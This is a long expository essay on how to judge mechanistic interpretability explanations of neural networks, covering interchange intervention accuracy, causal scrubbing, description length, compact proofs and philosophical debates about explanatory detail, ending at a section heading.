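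The same-or-different task has sixteen possible binary inputs, which give 256 ordered pairs of base and source. Swapping B1 changes the causal model's answer only when the first pair matches in one input but not in the other, which is true of 128 base-source pairs. If B1 is aligned with a unit that has no effect on the output, the network keeps its original answer after every swap. This agrees with the causal model in the other 128 base-source pairs, so a useless alignment has an IIA of 50 per cent.

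That figure depends on the balance of the inputs. If the first pair matched in 95 per cent of them, base and source would differ in B1 only 9.5 per cent of the time, and the useless alignment would score 90.5 per cent.

Reporting accuracy on the informative swaps separately is therefore worthwhile. The small "and" network from earlier has an IIA of 81.25 per cent over all 32 swaps, but only 50 per cent over the eight where the model predicts a change. The network's output switches correctly in the four swaps where it should go from true to false, but fails to switch in the four where it should go from false to true.

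Base and source have different answers in half of all pairs, so V also has 128 informative swaps. This count alone therefore doesn't show that V is too coarse. Unlike V, B1 has some swaps that should produce an answer neither input produces by itself, as in the earlier swap where two inputs with the answer "no" combined to give "yes".

| Variable | Pairs | Prediction differs from the base's answer | Prediction differs from both inputs' answers |
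|---|---|---|---|
| None (trivial model) | 256 | 0 | 0 |
| V, the final answer | 256 | 128 | 0 |
| B1, on all sixteen inputs | 256 | 128 | 64 |
| B1, only on inputs whose second pair matches | 64 | 32 | 0 |

The last row is the model that covers eight inputs and copies B1, the comparison of the first pair, to the output. On those eight inputs the comparison is the same as the answer, so no swap among them can show whether the network has a separate variable for it. Covering fewer inputs can make a model empty even when its diagram stays the same.

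The count is also limited when two properties always occur together in the inputs. Lee and colleagues imagine a network that translates into Spanish and has a neuron that makes it choose a masculine word. In their example, all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male", and no swap within the data can show which, although only a "doctor" neuron would show a bias about professions. Separating the two would require adding sentences about men who aren't doctors, or doctors who aren't men.

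Both counts concern interventions. A related quantity, strength, is how much of a task a model covers. It matters when one has to trade it against accuracy.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether the variables in a model have the effects it predicts. In 2022 Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a test that works mainly from the other side, by changing everything that should make no difference. They describe it in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a post from the AI safety organisation where they worked. The name refers to scrubbing away every causal relationship that should not matter if the hypothesis is right. A hypothesis assigns some parts of the network to the variables of a simpler graph, and by leaving out the other parts it declares them irrelevant. The test then goes as follows:

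1. Pick a random reference input and start at the network's output.
2. For each part that feeds into the output and has a variable assigned to it, pick another random input on which the variable has the same value. The part must now take the activations that belong to this new input.
3. For the parts that feed into the output but appear nowhere in the hypothesis, pick any input at random and use their activations from that.
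4. Treat each assigned part in the same way, with its new input as the reference, and continue back to the network's inputs.
5. Run the network on this mixture, repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are, with the ordinary average loss.

A score of 100 per cent means the loss is the same as before, and 0 per cent means it is as high as when the right answers are shuffled.

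In the hand-built network, the reference input is 0,0,1,0. Its first pair matches, its second pair doesn't, and the answer is no. If we replace the values of the first two hidden units with those from 1,1,0,1, whose first pair also matches, and the values of the other two with those from 1,0,0,1, whose second pair also doesn't match, the layer then holds 0,0,0,1. The answer is still no, as the circuit implies.

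Redwood Research describe a hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist" because it lists the swaps that the test must not make. The test makes as many other swaps as it can, so a hypothesis that rules out every swap is certain to pass. The trivial model is such a hypothesis. Its only variables are the input and the output, so a replacement input would have to match the reference input in every respect. Only the reference input itself does, so nothing gets swapped and the score is 100 per cent.

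The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that one can always replace the simpler graph with a lookup table, and that the method checks whether an interpretation is faithful, not whether it is mechanistic. The researchers preferred more specific hypotheses but had no settled way to reward them. One idea was a budget that limits how far a hypothesis may restrict the random swaps.

Causal scrubbing detects missing causes well but missing steps poorly. If a hypothesis is that the answer copies B1, with no mention of the second pair, it implies that the pair is irrelevant. Scrubbing then replaces that pair at random, and the network is right only half the time. A hypothesis that drops B2 but still lets the answer depend directly on A3 and A4 is only less detailed, and it passes.

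Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They first claimed that three attention heads inform the output, and described what each one checks. Their second claim explained how two of the heads get their information, and their third explained how the remaining head does. The first two claims together scored 88 per cent, the first and third 84 per cent, and all three 72 per cent. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. Someone who picked the highest score would therefore choose a less detailed hypothesis, even if the added detail was mostly right.

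In a second experiment, they studied induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. Their first hypothesis scored 35 per cent and an improved one 86 per cent. Two of the main changes let the heads use more information. The improved hypothesis may well describe the network better, but it also treats less information as irrelevant, and that alone tends to raise the score.

### When the tests disagree

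Neither causal scrubbing nor interchange interventions is simply the stricter test. Each can accept a hypothesis that the other rejects.

Consider a network that adds up a list of numbers and always gets a total that is 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1, equally often. To test the false hypothesis that the last number doesn't matter, scrubbing replaces that number at random. The error then falls to 0 in a quarter of the cases, rises to 4 in another quarter and stays at 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Interchange interventions compare outputs one at a time and would show that half of them had changed.

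Conversely, a perfect IIA is a warning sign if none of the swaps changes the answer, because such swaps are uninformative. Suppose a network checks five times whether a number is between 5 and 10, then goes with the majority. A false hypothesis says that two of these parts check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and the fifth checks both, and that the answer is yes only if at least four of the five checks pass. Swapping one part at a time never changes the answer in the network or in the hypothesis, so IIA is 100 per cent even though the hypothesis is false.

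Swapping two parts at once reveals the mistake. If the base is 7 and the first two parts take their values from a run on 1, the hypothesis has three checks left and predicts no, while three of the network's five parts still vote yes. Causal scrubbing also rejects the hypothesis, because it swaps everything at once. If the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, all equally likely, the network normally outputs yes a third of the time, but only 23 per cent of the time after scrubbing.

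A third kind of false hypothesis adds a variable that has no effect on the answer and aligns it with an idle part of the network. It passes interchange intervention tests because the causal model predicts no change in the output and none occurs. IIA compares only outputs, so it doesn't show whether the idle part holds the variable's value.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty measures of explanation quality on ten simulated systems. Each system had an accepted explanation and deliberately broken versions of the system or the explanation. The only measures that reliably distinguished the valid explanations from the broken ones were causal measures that included interventions on parts the explanation left out. This is good evidence for testing omissions directly, as causal scrubbing does, although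 simulated systems with agreed explanations are easier cases than a language model.

### Merging states that have different effects

A model can make plenty of predictions and still be too coarse. The standard example is again total cholesterol, which Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discussed in 2004. The question of what would happen if a patient's total rose by 20 points is ambiguous, because the answer depends on whether LDL or HDL rose.

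A network with two hidden units can have the same problem. Suppose its output is y = h1 − h2, and a high-level model keeps only the sum, h1 + h2. Both units start at 0, and we want to set the sum to 1.

| How we set the sum to 1 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only h1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change only h2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Change both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three are legitimate ways to carry out the same high-level intervention, and the alignment map determines which one we use. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the two units into coordinates for their sum and their difference. Changing the sum then keeps the difference fixed, as in the last row, and the sum would seem to have no effect. A different linear map, with the sum and h2 as its coordinates, would give the first row, and the sum would seem to have a large effect. Anyone who reports the effect of such a variable therefore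 has to say what they held fixed.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that this difficulty affects most uses of causal abstraction. Researchers explain what an intervention on a coarse variable means by translating it into an intervention on finer variables, but the finer variables may be ambiguous too. Neural networks are an exception, because there is little doubt about what it means to set a neuron's activation to 0.7. The high-level variables introduce the ambiguity, so researchers can always test for it.

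Xia and Bareinboim's abstract invariance condition allows states to be merged only if they have the same downstream effects under all background conditions. In the two-unit network, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum but give different outputs, so merging them violates the condition. B1 in the same-or-different network also merges (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it satisfies the condition.

To test a variable, a researcher can keep the base input fixed and swap in the corresponding part's activations from many source inputs that share one value of the variable. If the output varies, the variable groups together cases that the network treats differently. For example, the faulty version of B1 from earlier counts the first pair as a match whenever its first object is not smaller than its second. When the base's second pair matches, a source starting 0,0 gives yes and a source starting 1,0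 gives no, although both have the same value of B1.

This bad variable has an overall IIA of 75 per cent, well above the 50 per cent for a useless one. All the errors come from the quarter of sources that start 1,0. If only one source in a hundred started that way, IIA would be 99 per cent, but the merger would be just as wrong for those sources. Méloux and colleagues' measure partly addresses this problem by choosing a high-level intervention first and then sampling from the low-level interventions that could carry it out. The measure could stabilise after as few as 30 sampled interventions, but a researcher still has to look deliberately for any error-causing state that is rare among the samples.

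### Averaging over the merged states

People sometimes want to keep a variable that merges too much because the finer one is unmanageable. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, by Xia and Bareinboim, offers a consistent way to do this, called a projected abstraction. It splits the low-level variable into a part the model keeps and a part it hides, and treats the hidden part as randomness in the downstream variables. Setting the coarse variable to a value then means drawing one of the merged states at random, so the model predicts a probability.

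In one example, two insurance companies sell the same three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. The chance that a claim succeeds is 0.9 under plans 1 and 3 but only 0.1 under plan 2. The first company sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, and the second company does the reverse. If a data scientist merges plans 1 and 2 into "cheap", the chance of success under a cheap plan is 0.74 for the first company's customers and 0.26 for the second's. If the companies are equally common, the average is 0.5.

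These figures are correct, but they can mislead. No customer has a plan with a success rate of 0.5, so the average is of little use to someone choosing a plan. The company also seems to affect claims among people with the same type of plan, whereas in the full model it affects only which plan they get. If the first company started to sell more of plan 2, its figure of 0.74 would fall, even though neither plan had changed.

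Averages over a network's states have the same weaknesses. Suppose that when the sum is 1, the two-unit network is in state (1, 0) nine times out of ten and in state (0, 1) the rest of the time. Its average output is then 0.8, which is a fair prediction of the mean for similar inputs. But the average doesn't show that the output is −1 in state (0, 1), and it could be negative for a new set of inputs.

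### When a coarse model is enough

Coarse models can still be useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that monitoring or steering a network may require less precision than guaranteeing how it will behave. Even V can be worth finding. Suppose a researcher shows that a chat model's decision to refuse is already present halfway through its layers, and that changing it there changes the response. This doesn't explain how the network reaches the decision, but it is informative because the same claim is false of many other layers. It may be all someone needs to know to build an early alarm.

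A projected abstraction can be good enough for similar reasons. If a regulator wants to know what fraction of claims will succeed among people who already have cheap plans, and the mix of plans is stable, 0.5 is the right answer.

Coarse claims are also more likely to be true. Buck Shlegeris, one of the Redwood Research authors, later wrote that the team gave up interpretability research partly because their explanations scored so poorly under causal scrubbing. He doubts that anyone has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size, and recommends judging work on a network's internals by how much it helps with practical tasks. His doubt doesn't justify giving up the search for intermediate steps, since an explanation that recovers 72 per cent of a network's performance can still include some of them. But practical usefulness is a sensible standard for someone with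 a specific task, who can safely use a weak claim as long as they don't mistake it for an account of how the network works.

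## Recognising a model that is too fine

The identity model is the network used as its own causal model, with every activation as a separate variable. Its IIA is perfect by definition, because swapping a part of the network and swapping the same part of the model are the same operation. It also passes every check for being too coarse, because it predicts the result of every swap and never merges states with different effects. But it doesn't explain how the network works, because it is the network itself with nothing simplified.

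Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept the identity model as a valid interpretation but call it "not very useful". They define an explanation's interpretive compression as the distance between the two most different networks that it would fit. Under a fixed alignment, the identity model fits only one network, so its compression is zero. A model with a single variable that computes the whole task fits every network that solves the task, so its compression is as high as possible. A useful explanation has to lie between these extremes, but the measure doesn't determine where.

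### A chip with every transistor visible

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors connect, accurately enough to simulate it running video games. The simulation gives the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, far more than anyone can record from a brain.

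In one experiment, researchers removed one transistor at a time from a chip and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games, but calling some of these "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading because they belong to general-purpose parts such as adders. Other methods found equally misleading patterns. For example, the activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it.

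People designed the chip, so we know what a good explanation of it looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers, and stores the result. The adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. An engineer can follow the addition without thinking about transistors. The transistor-level model contains everything needed to work out that there is an adder, but somebody still has to find the right way to group the transistors.

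The experiment shows that complete data is not enough, but not that the task is hopeless. Jonas and Kording only simulated the start of three games, and they suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. The parts of a trained network may also be harder to group than those of a chip, since nobody designed the network in modules.

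Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people understand this code. People can also inspect all of the millions of weights that training produces, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how the trained network works. In their view, meaningful understanding has so far always required a compact description.

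### Merging variables

The simplest test for excess detail is to merge two variables, or two values of one variable, and see whether any prediction of interest changes. If none does, the distinction between them is unnecessary for the question. By this test, the three-valued B1 in the same-or-different circuit is too fine. So is the identity model of that network, which treats the two units behind B1 as separate variables even though a question about the first comparison never requires changing only one of them.

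The researcher has to decide beforehand which predictions matter. If we merge B1 and B2 into one variable that records only whether they are equal, we get V, which holds only the final answer. The merged model is enough for someone who only wants the answers, but it can't predict what happens when the first comparison changes and the second doesn't.

If the test allows small changes, each merged model should be compared with the original model, not with the previous merged model. Otherwise, if nine hidden states had refusal rates of 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, a rule that accepts differences of 0.1 between neighbours could merge them one by one into a single class.

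This test is better for simplifying an existing model than for finding a new one. The microprocessor has about six million pairs of transistors, and merging any single pair would not reveal the adder, because the adder appears only when someone groups many transistors at once.

### Predicting without running the network

A second test is whether a person can predict the network's behaviour from the model with less work than running the network. In the same-or-different task, the circuit requires three comparisons, while working through the thirteen-variable network by hand takes more than twenty arithmetic steps. The identity model never saves any work, because using it means running the network.

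Simulatability is the ability to predict a system's behaviour from an explanation of it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions from earlier work by Hase and Bansal. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the original output and predicts the output for a changed input. For a causal model, one can add a third version, in which the person predicts the result of an intervention inside the network.

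People may predict well without using the explanation, since anyone who knows the task can tell whether two pairs match. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore uses two phases to test whether people predict better after seeing the explanation. Language models are a cheaper substitute for human participants, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can bypass the explanation. Good test questions can't be answered from knowledge of the task alone. Examples include which inputs the network gets wrong and which swaps produce an unexpected answer.

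### Counting bits

The third test compares description lengths. According to the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one with the smallest total of

bits to state the model + bits to list its exceptions.

Suppose a network adds three whole numbers, each from 1 to 10. There are 1,000 possible inputs and 28 possible answers, from 3 to 30. Writing down one answer takes log₂ 28, or about 4.81, bits, so a full table of the network's answers takes about 4,807 bits.

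The alternative is the formula a + b + c, which we can assume takes 50 bits to write down. If the network gets 20 sums wrong, the description also has to list those exceptions. Each one takes about 14.8 bits: just under 10 to identify the input and 4.81 to give the network's answer. The total is about 345 bits, one-fourteenth of the table's length. The formula with its exceptions stops being shorter than the table at about 322 exceptions, when the network gets almost a third of its sums wrong.

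The identity model does worse than either. Even a tiny network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each takes 16,000 bits to write down, more than three times as many as the table. (*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) makes the same complaint about describing a network neuron by neuron, which is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long.)

Description length also shows when to add a little detail. If a special rule takes 40 bits to describe, it is worth including when it accounts for three or more of the exceptions, because listing three individually takes about 44 bits. If the rule accounts for only two, including it makes the model too fine.

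However, counting only the bits needed for ordinary answers can favour the trivial model. The same-or-different task has sixteen yes-or-no answers, so a table of them takes 16 bits, and a description of the circuit is unlikely to be that short. But if the description must also give the results of swaps, the table needs another 512 bits, one for each pair of inputs and each of B1 and B2, while the circuit description only has to add which units represent the two variables.

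### How finely to divide a computation

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) use description length to decide how many parts a model should have. Splitting a computation into smaller parts makes each part easier to describe, but it lengthens the list of which part feeds into which. A split is worthwhile only if it shortens the total description of the parts by more than it lengthens that list.

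For example, an extended version of the same-or-different task has eight binary objects in four pairs. The model compares the objects in each pair, then compares the four results two at a time, and finally compares the last two results, for a total of seven comparisons.

| Description | Bits for the parts | Bits for the wiring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table with all 256 answers | 256 | 0 | 256 |
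| Seven comparisons | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| 35 NAND gates | 4 | 420 | 424 |

The model has fifteen variables, seven of which are comparisons. Its description gives the four-entry table for a comparison once, then names the two inputs to each comparison, using 4 bits per name. A comparison can also be built from five NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. A model made of these gates has 43 variables, so each name takes 6 bits, and the description is longer than the model's full input-output table. Describing a group of five gates once and reusing it would shorten the description, but it would also bring back the comparison as a unit.

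Gauderis and colleagues separate the length of this formal description from the difficulty of understanding the parts, which depends on the reader. A split may shorten the description and still leave parts that nobody understands. It improves the explanation only if it shortens the description by at least as much as it adds difficulty. This rule is sensible, but there is no agreed way to measure the difficulty in bits.

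A description can also look like a set of mechanisms when it is really a lookup table. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a network's weights into components and try to use as few of them as possible for each input. They point out that one could cheat by inventing a separate component for every input that gives the network's answer to that input alone. Such a model would be perfect on the training data and use only one component at a time, but one could build it without looking inside the network.

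Their method guards against this by requiring that the output stay the same when any combination of the components an input doesn't need is switched off, fully or partly. In a language model with 67 million parameters, this requirement held only in part. When they searched for harmful combinations, those found after 20 steps did moderate damage, and those found after 320 steps changed the outputs drastically.

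### Proof length as a measure of detail

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured the extra work that detail requires in another way, by proving how accurate a network is. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. Each network has a single attention head, which gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to.

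Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and the argument shows that the bound is valid for any weights. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies, which rely on the explanation of the network to different degrees.

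| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Checks combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Checks combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Combinations of two, with a simplified account of attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

Brute force runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. In one respect this is the finest explanation possible, because it treats every input as a separate case and ignores anything the inputs have in common. The last column counts the values that an explanation leaves to be looked up. For brute force, these are the network's 64 output scores for each input, or 2³⁰ values in total. Brute force gives an exact figure, but it soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer, and the researchers could use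 it only on inputs of up to four numbers.

The next strategy uses how attention blends the input numbers. If the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on blends of them, so the program doesn't have to check every set of four. This takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and lowers the guarantee by less than five points. The shorter strategies also group the numbers far below the largest one and assume the most harmful member of the group is present.

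Leaving out structure loosens the bound because a proof has to use the worst case for anything it doesn't explain. The networks' real accuracy is 99.9 per cent in every row, so the bound's fall to 70 per cent reflects only what the explanation leaves out. Small approximation errors can also add up quickly in the proof. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation of the product is very accurate. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately, the proof had to allow for the worst possible combination of errors, and the bound became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

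The third and fourth rows are the best evidence that understanding matters, not just computing effort. Both strategies take about the same number of operations, but the refinement doubles the guarantee. It uses the fact that some quantities hardly vary with one of their inputs, so the proof can avoid combining worst cases that cannot occur together. Across the 151 networks, bounds were also tighter where the simplified account of attention was more accurate. This evidence is weaker, because even in the clearest case that accuracy explained only about 41 per cent of the variation.

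*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test accuracy and simplicity together. But these proofs do not determine how detailed a model should be, which depends on the guarantee required. A guarantee of 90 per cent requires the proof in the second row, while a proof with a sixteenth of the operations is enough for 60 per cent.

### From toy networks to language models

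The transformers in that study had no MLP layers, the layers of ordinary neurons that make up much of a normal transformer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a layer, with 512 neurons, in a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 59. Earlier studies had established what the layer computes by running it on every input, which, like brute force, compresses nothing.

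Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, whose height depends on the input and whose width depends on the neuron's weights. With this description, they could calculate an upper limit on the layer's error without trying every input. The limits were 48 to 70 per cent of the size of the integral, depending on the part of the calculation, whereas the true errors were 3 to 5 per cent. Any limit below 100 per cent shows that the description captures something, but a tenfold gap is large. The researchers attribute the gap to not fully understanding how errors from unevenly spaced rectangles cancel out.

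*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) extended compact proofs to a broader family of mathematical tasks. According to the summary in *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a more detailed account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. Extra detail can therefore be worth having when it describes real structure.

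The main obstacle to larger networks is that people have to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* also tries to remove this obstacle, by showing how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds features across several layers at once. The resulting bounds are informative for single MLP layers but still too loose to guarantee anything about a whole language model.

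Much of the looseness comes from several features affecting the same neuron, because the proof has to allow for their interaction. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions, on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model. They then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron for each piece of text. In the model's middle layer, a crosscoder trained with the penalty retained 63 per cent of its performance, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary one. Variables that interact less are easier to describe one at a time, so this kind of training could let a causal model explain more at the same level of detail.

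*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a narrower approach, using an automatic solver to check whether a short symbolic explanation exactly matches a circuit on a stated set of inputs. If the two differ, the solver can return a counterexample. In terms of description length, the explanation must then either list the counterexample as an exception or be changed to cover it.

### Does the result depend on the language?

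The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The 50 bits for a + b + c assume a language that already has a symbol for addition. Without one, the formula would also have to define addition. The length of the exception list depends on how we encode it. Instead of naming each exception, we could use one bit per input to mark whether it is an exception, then give the answers for the marked inputs. With 20 exceptions, this raises the total from 345 bits to about 1,146, but the formula and its exceptions now take fewer bits than the table until there are about 781 exceptions, instead of 322.

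A standard result in information theory is that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This difference hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it could easily be larger than a small causal model's entire description.

The larger the gap in bits between two models, the less the result usually depends on the choice of language. With 20 exceptions, the formula could take up about 4,500 bits, 90 times the assumed figure, before the table became shorter, and no sensible choice of language would reverse that result. A difference of 10 bits between models at neighbouring levels of detail shows very little. Researchers should choose the language before they compare models, use it for all of them, and treat the result as a tie if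 another reasonable language reverses it.

Nobody yet has a good general way to measure how simple a component's computation is in a real network. Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a principled measure and use stand-ins, such as how often a component is needed.

### Networks with no short description

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that every network has a compact description, and they illustrate this by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. A player who follows three rules will never lose at tic-tac-toe, even though 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go perfectly, and any short set would leave out rules that matter a great deal. A network that recognises objects may be more like Go, because much of what it has learned consists of facts about the world. When they wrote in 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a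 large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out the opposite view, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the general methods networks learn. This is a conjecture, but some evidence supports the idea that general methods are simpler. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how some networks first memorise their training examples and much later switch abruptly to a general solution. Their internal complexity, measured by description length or a similar measure, typically falls when they switch.

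Even where the facts can't be compressed, the way a network uses them may have a short description. Suppose a network knows the state capital for each of 1,000 American cities. Listing one of 50 capitals for every city takes about 5,644 bits. A model that goes from city to state and then from state to capital takes 5,644 bits for the first step and 282 for the second, so the intermediate variable makes the description slightly longer. But if the network also knows each state's governor, listing the capital and the governor separately for every city takes 11,288 bits, while the model with a variable for the state takes only 6,208. Nearly all of those bits still list facts, but the variable now shortens the description because the network uses it twice.

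Some researchers are looking for guarantees that don't depend on a short explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, responded to that work in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. ARC wants to verify a network's behaviour with explanations written as mathematics instead of ordinary language. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explains why this might work for networks with no compact description people can understand. A person might be able to check each step of such an argument without grasping the whole.

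## Whether more detail makes a better explanation

Measures that count bits or proof steps penalize unnecessary detail, but philosophers of science disagree about whether such detail also makes an explanation worse. When a detailed account and a simpler one are both true, some think the simpler one explains more, while others think it is only easier to read.

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known example in 1975, and *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) gives the measurements. A wooden board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam's explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid and the peg is too wide for the round hole, since its face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. One could also derive this result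 from a description of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam thought the particles added only irrelevant detail, because any particles that made up a rigid peg and board of the same dimensions would give the same result.

He didn't mind whether people called the particle story a "terrible" explanation or no explanation at all. But he insisted that the shorter story is objectively better because it is more general, and general explanations bring out the laws that science looks for.

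For example, when the water in an electric kettle boils, steam heats a small disc made of two metals. One metal expands more than the other, so the disc suddenly flips to curve the other way and pushes a switch open. In a causal model with two variables, boiling turns off the power. A three-variable model adds D, which records whether the disc has flipped. Both models are true of this kettle. The two-variable model is better by Putnam's standard because it also covers kettles that have an electronic sensor instead of a disc.

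### Explaining too much

Sober replies that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. It would be a mistake to say that the peg goes through the square hole because it is green, since the colour has no effect on whether the peg fits. The particles do have an effect, even if few people want that much detail.

We can't defend Putnam by testing whether the peg's dimensions, rather than its particles, cause it to go through one hole and not the other. If we change the particles but keep the dimensions, the result is the same, just as it is when we change the colour, so the particles seem equally irrelevant. But a fair comparison also requires changing the dimensions while leaving every particle as it was, which is impossible.

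Smoking is a better example of why a more detailed explanation can matter. Suppose all cigarette smoke contains one of two carcinogens. The first gives 20 per cent of the people who inhale it lung cancer, the second gives 5 per cent, and two-thirds of smokers inhale the first. The rate for all smokers is then 15 per cent, a weighted average that is wrong for both groups. By Putnam's standard, "he smoked" explains a patient's cancer better than "he inhaled the first carcinogen", because it is more general. But the more detailed explanation gives the right probability for this patient. Sober points out that the two substances might also tend to cause different tumours, which respond to different treatments.

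Preferring more general explanations also leads to odd results for causal chains. The disc would open the switch no matter what had heated it, even a hair dryer. Sober's argument about chains of this kind therefore implies that Putnam should conclude that the flipped disc explains why the power went off, and that the boiling explains it badly or not at all. So if we judge explanations by their generality, we should remove D when we compare different kettles, but remove the boiling when we compare different ways to heat a disc.

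Sober thinks scientists want both breadth and depth, and that "there is no objective rule concerning which is better". He would let us keep D or remove it, depending on what we want to know. He would object only to a variable that has no effect, such as the kettle's colour.

This tolerance applies only to accounts that we already know to be true. Someone who has never opened the kettle still has to find out whether it contains a disc. Sober accepts that a unified theory has an advantage at that stage, because it can often be expected to predict better than a disunified one that fits the data about equally well.

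His reply is a convincing answer to the claim that the particle story explains nothing, but a weaker argument for leaving the level of detail entirely to taste. Even if people choose different questions, how much detail each question needs could still be objective.

### Removing whatever makes no difference

Michael Strevens proposed a standard of this kind in a book published in 2008. In a short essay about it, also called *Depth*, Strevens (2011) distinguishes details that affect only how an event happens from those that affect whether it happens. A good explanation is the least detailed causal story that still guarantees the event, or at least makes it highly probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates the procedure with a breaking window. For the kettle, it goes like this:

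1. State the event. Here it is that the power went off, not that it went off with a loud click at 8.03.
2. Write down the full causal story, with every physical influence on the event and the laws involved. The event must follow logically from this story, and the derivation must run from cause to effect.
3. Remove every statement that the derivation doesn't need. The sound of a radio in the kitchen may have shaken the disc very slightly, but the power would have gone off anyway.
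4. Replace the remaining statements with weaker ones wherever the event still follows. "The disc reached 93.2 degrees" becomes "the disc passed the temperature at which it flips".
5. Stop when any further weakening would break the derivation or combine unrelated ways of producing the event.

The second half of step 5 is a requirement that Strevens calls cohesion. Without it, we could weaken "the disc flipped" to "the disc flipped, or a sensor cut the power, or someone pulled out the plug". The weaker statement is true and still implies that the power went off, but it no longer explains why that happened in this kettle.

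Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, illustrates the cohesion requirement with a girl called Suzy, who breaks a window with a rock. It helps to know that a rock of another colour would also have broken the window and that a much lighter one wouldn't, but not that a bomb would have. Cohesion has to apply to the whole process, not just its beginning, because processes that start out alike can break the window in different ways. For example, two projectiles might leave the launcher in almost the same way, but one hits the window while the other misses, breaks the sound barrier and shatters the glass with its sonic boom.

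Strevens would keep D because the two-variable model combines discs and electronic sensors, which work differently. One explanation can cover discs made of slightly different metals, since they work in much the same way. He does allow people to treat part of a system as a black box, taking for granted that it works without explaining how. Someone could remove D on that basis, but putting it back would deepen the explanation.

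Strevens's procedure also allows assumptions known to be false. The usual explanation of why a gas's pressure rises as its volume shrinks assumes that molecules never collide. Molecules do collide, but the collisions make no difference to this result, and he thinks leaving them out helps to communicate that. A model of the kettle could likewise assume that the disc flips instantly.

### How alike is alike enough?

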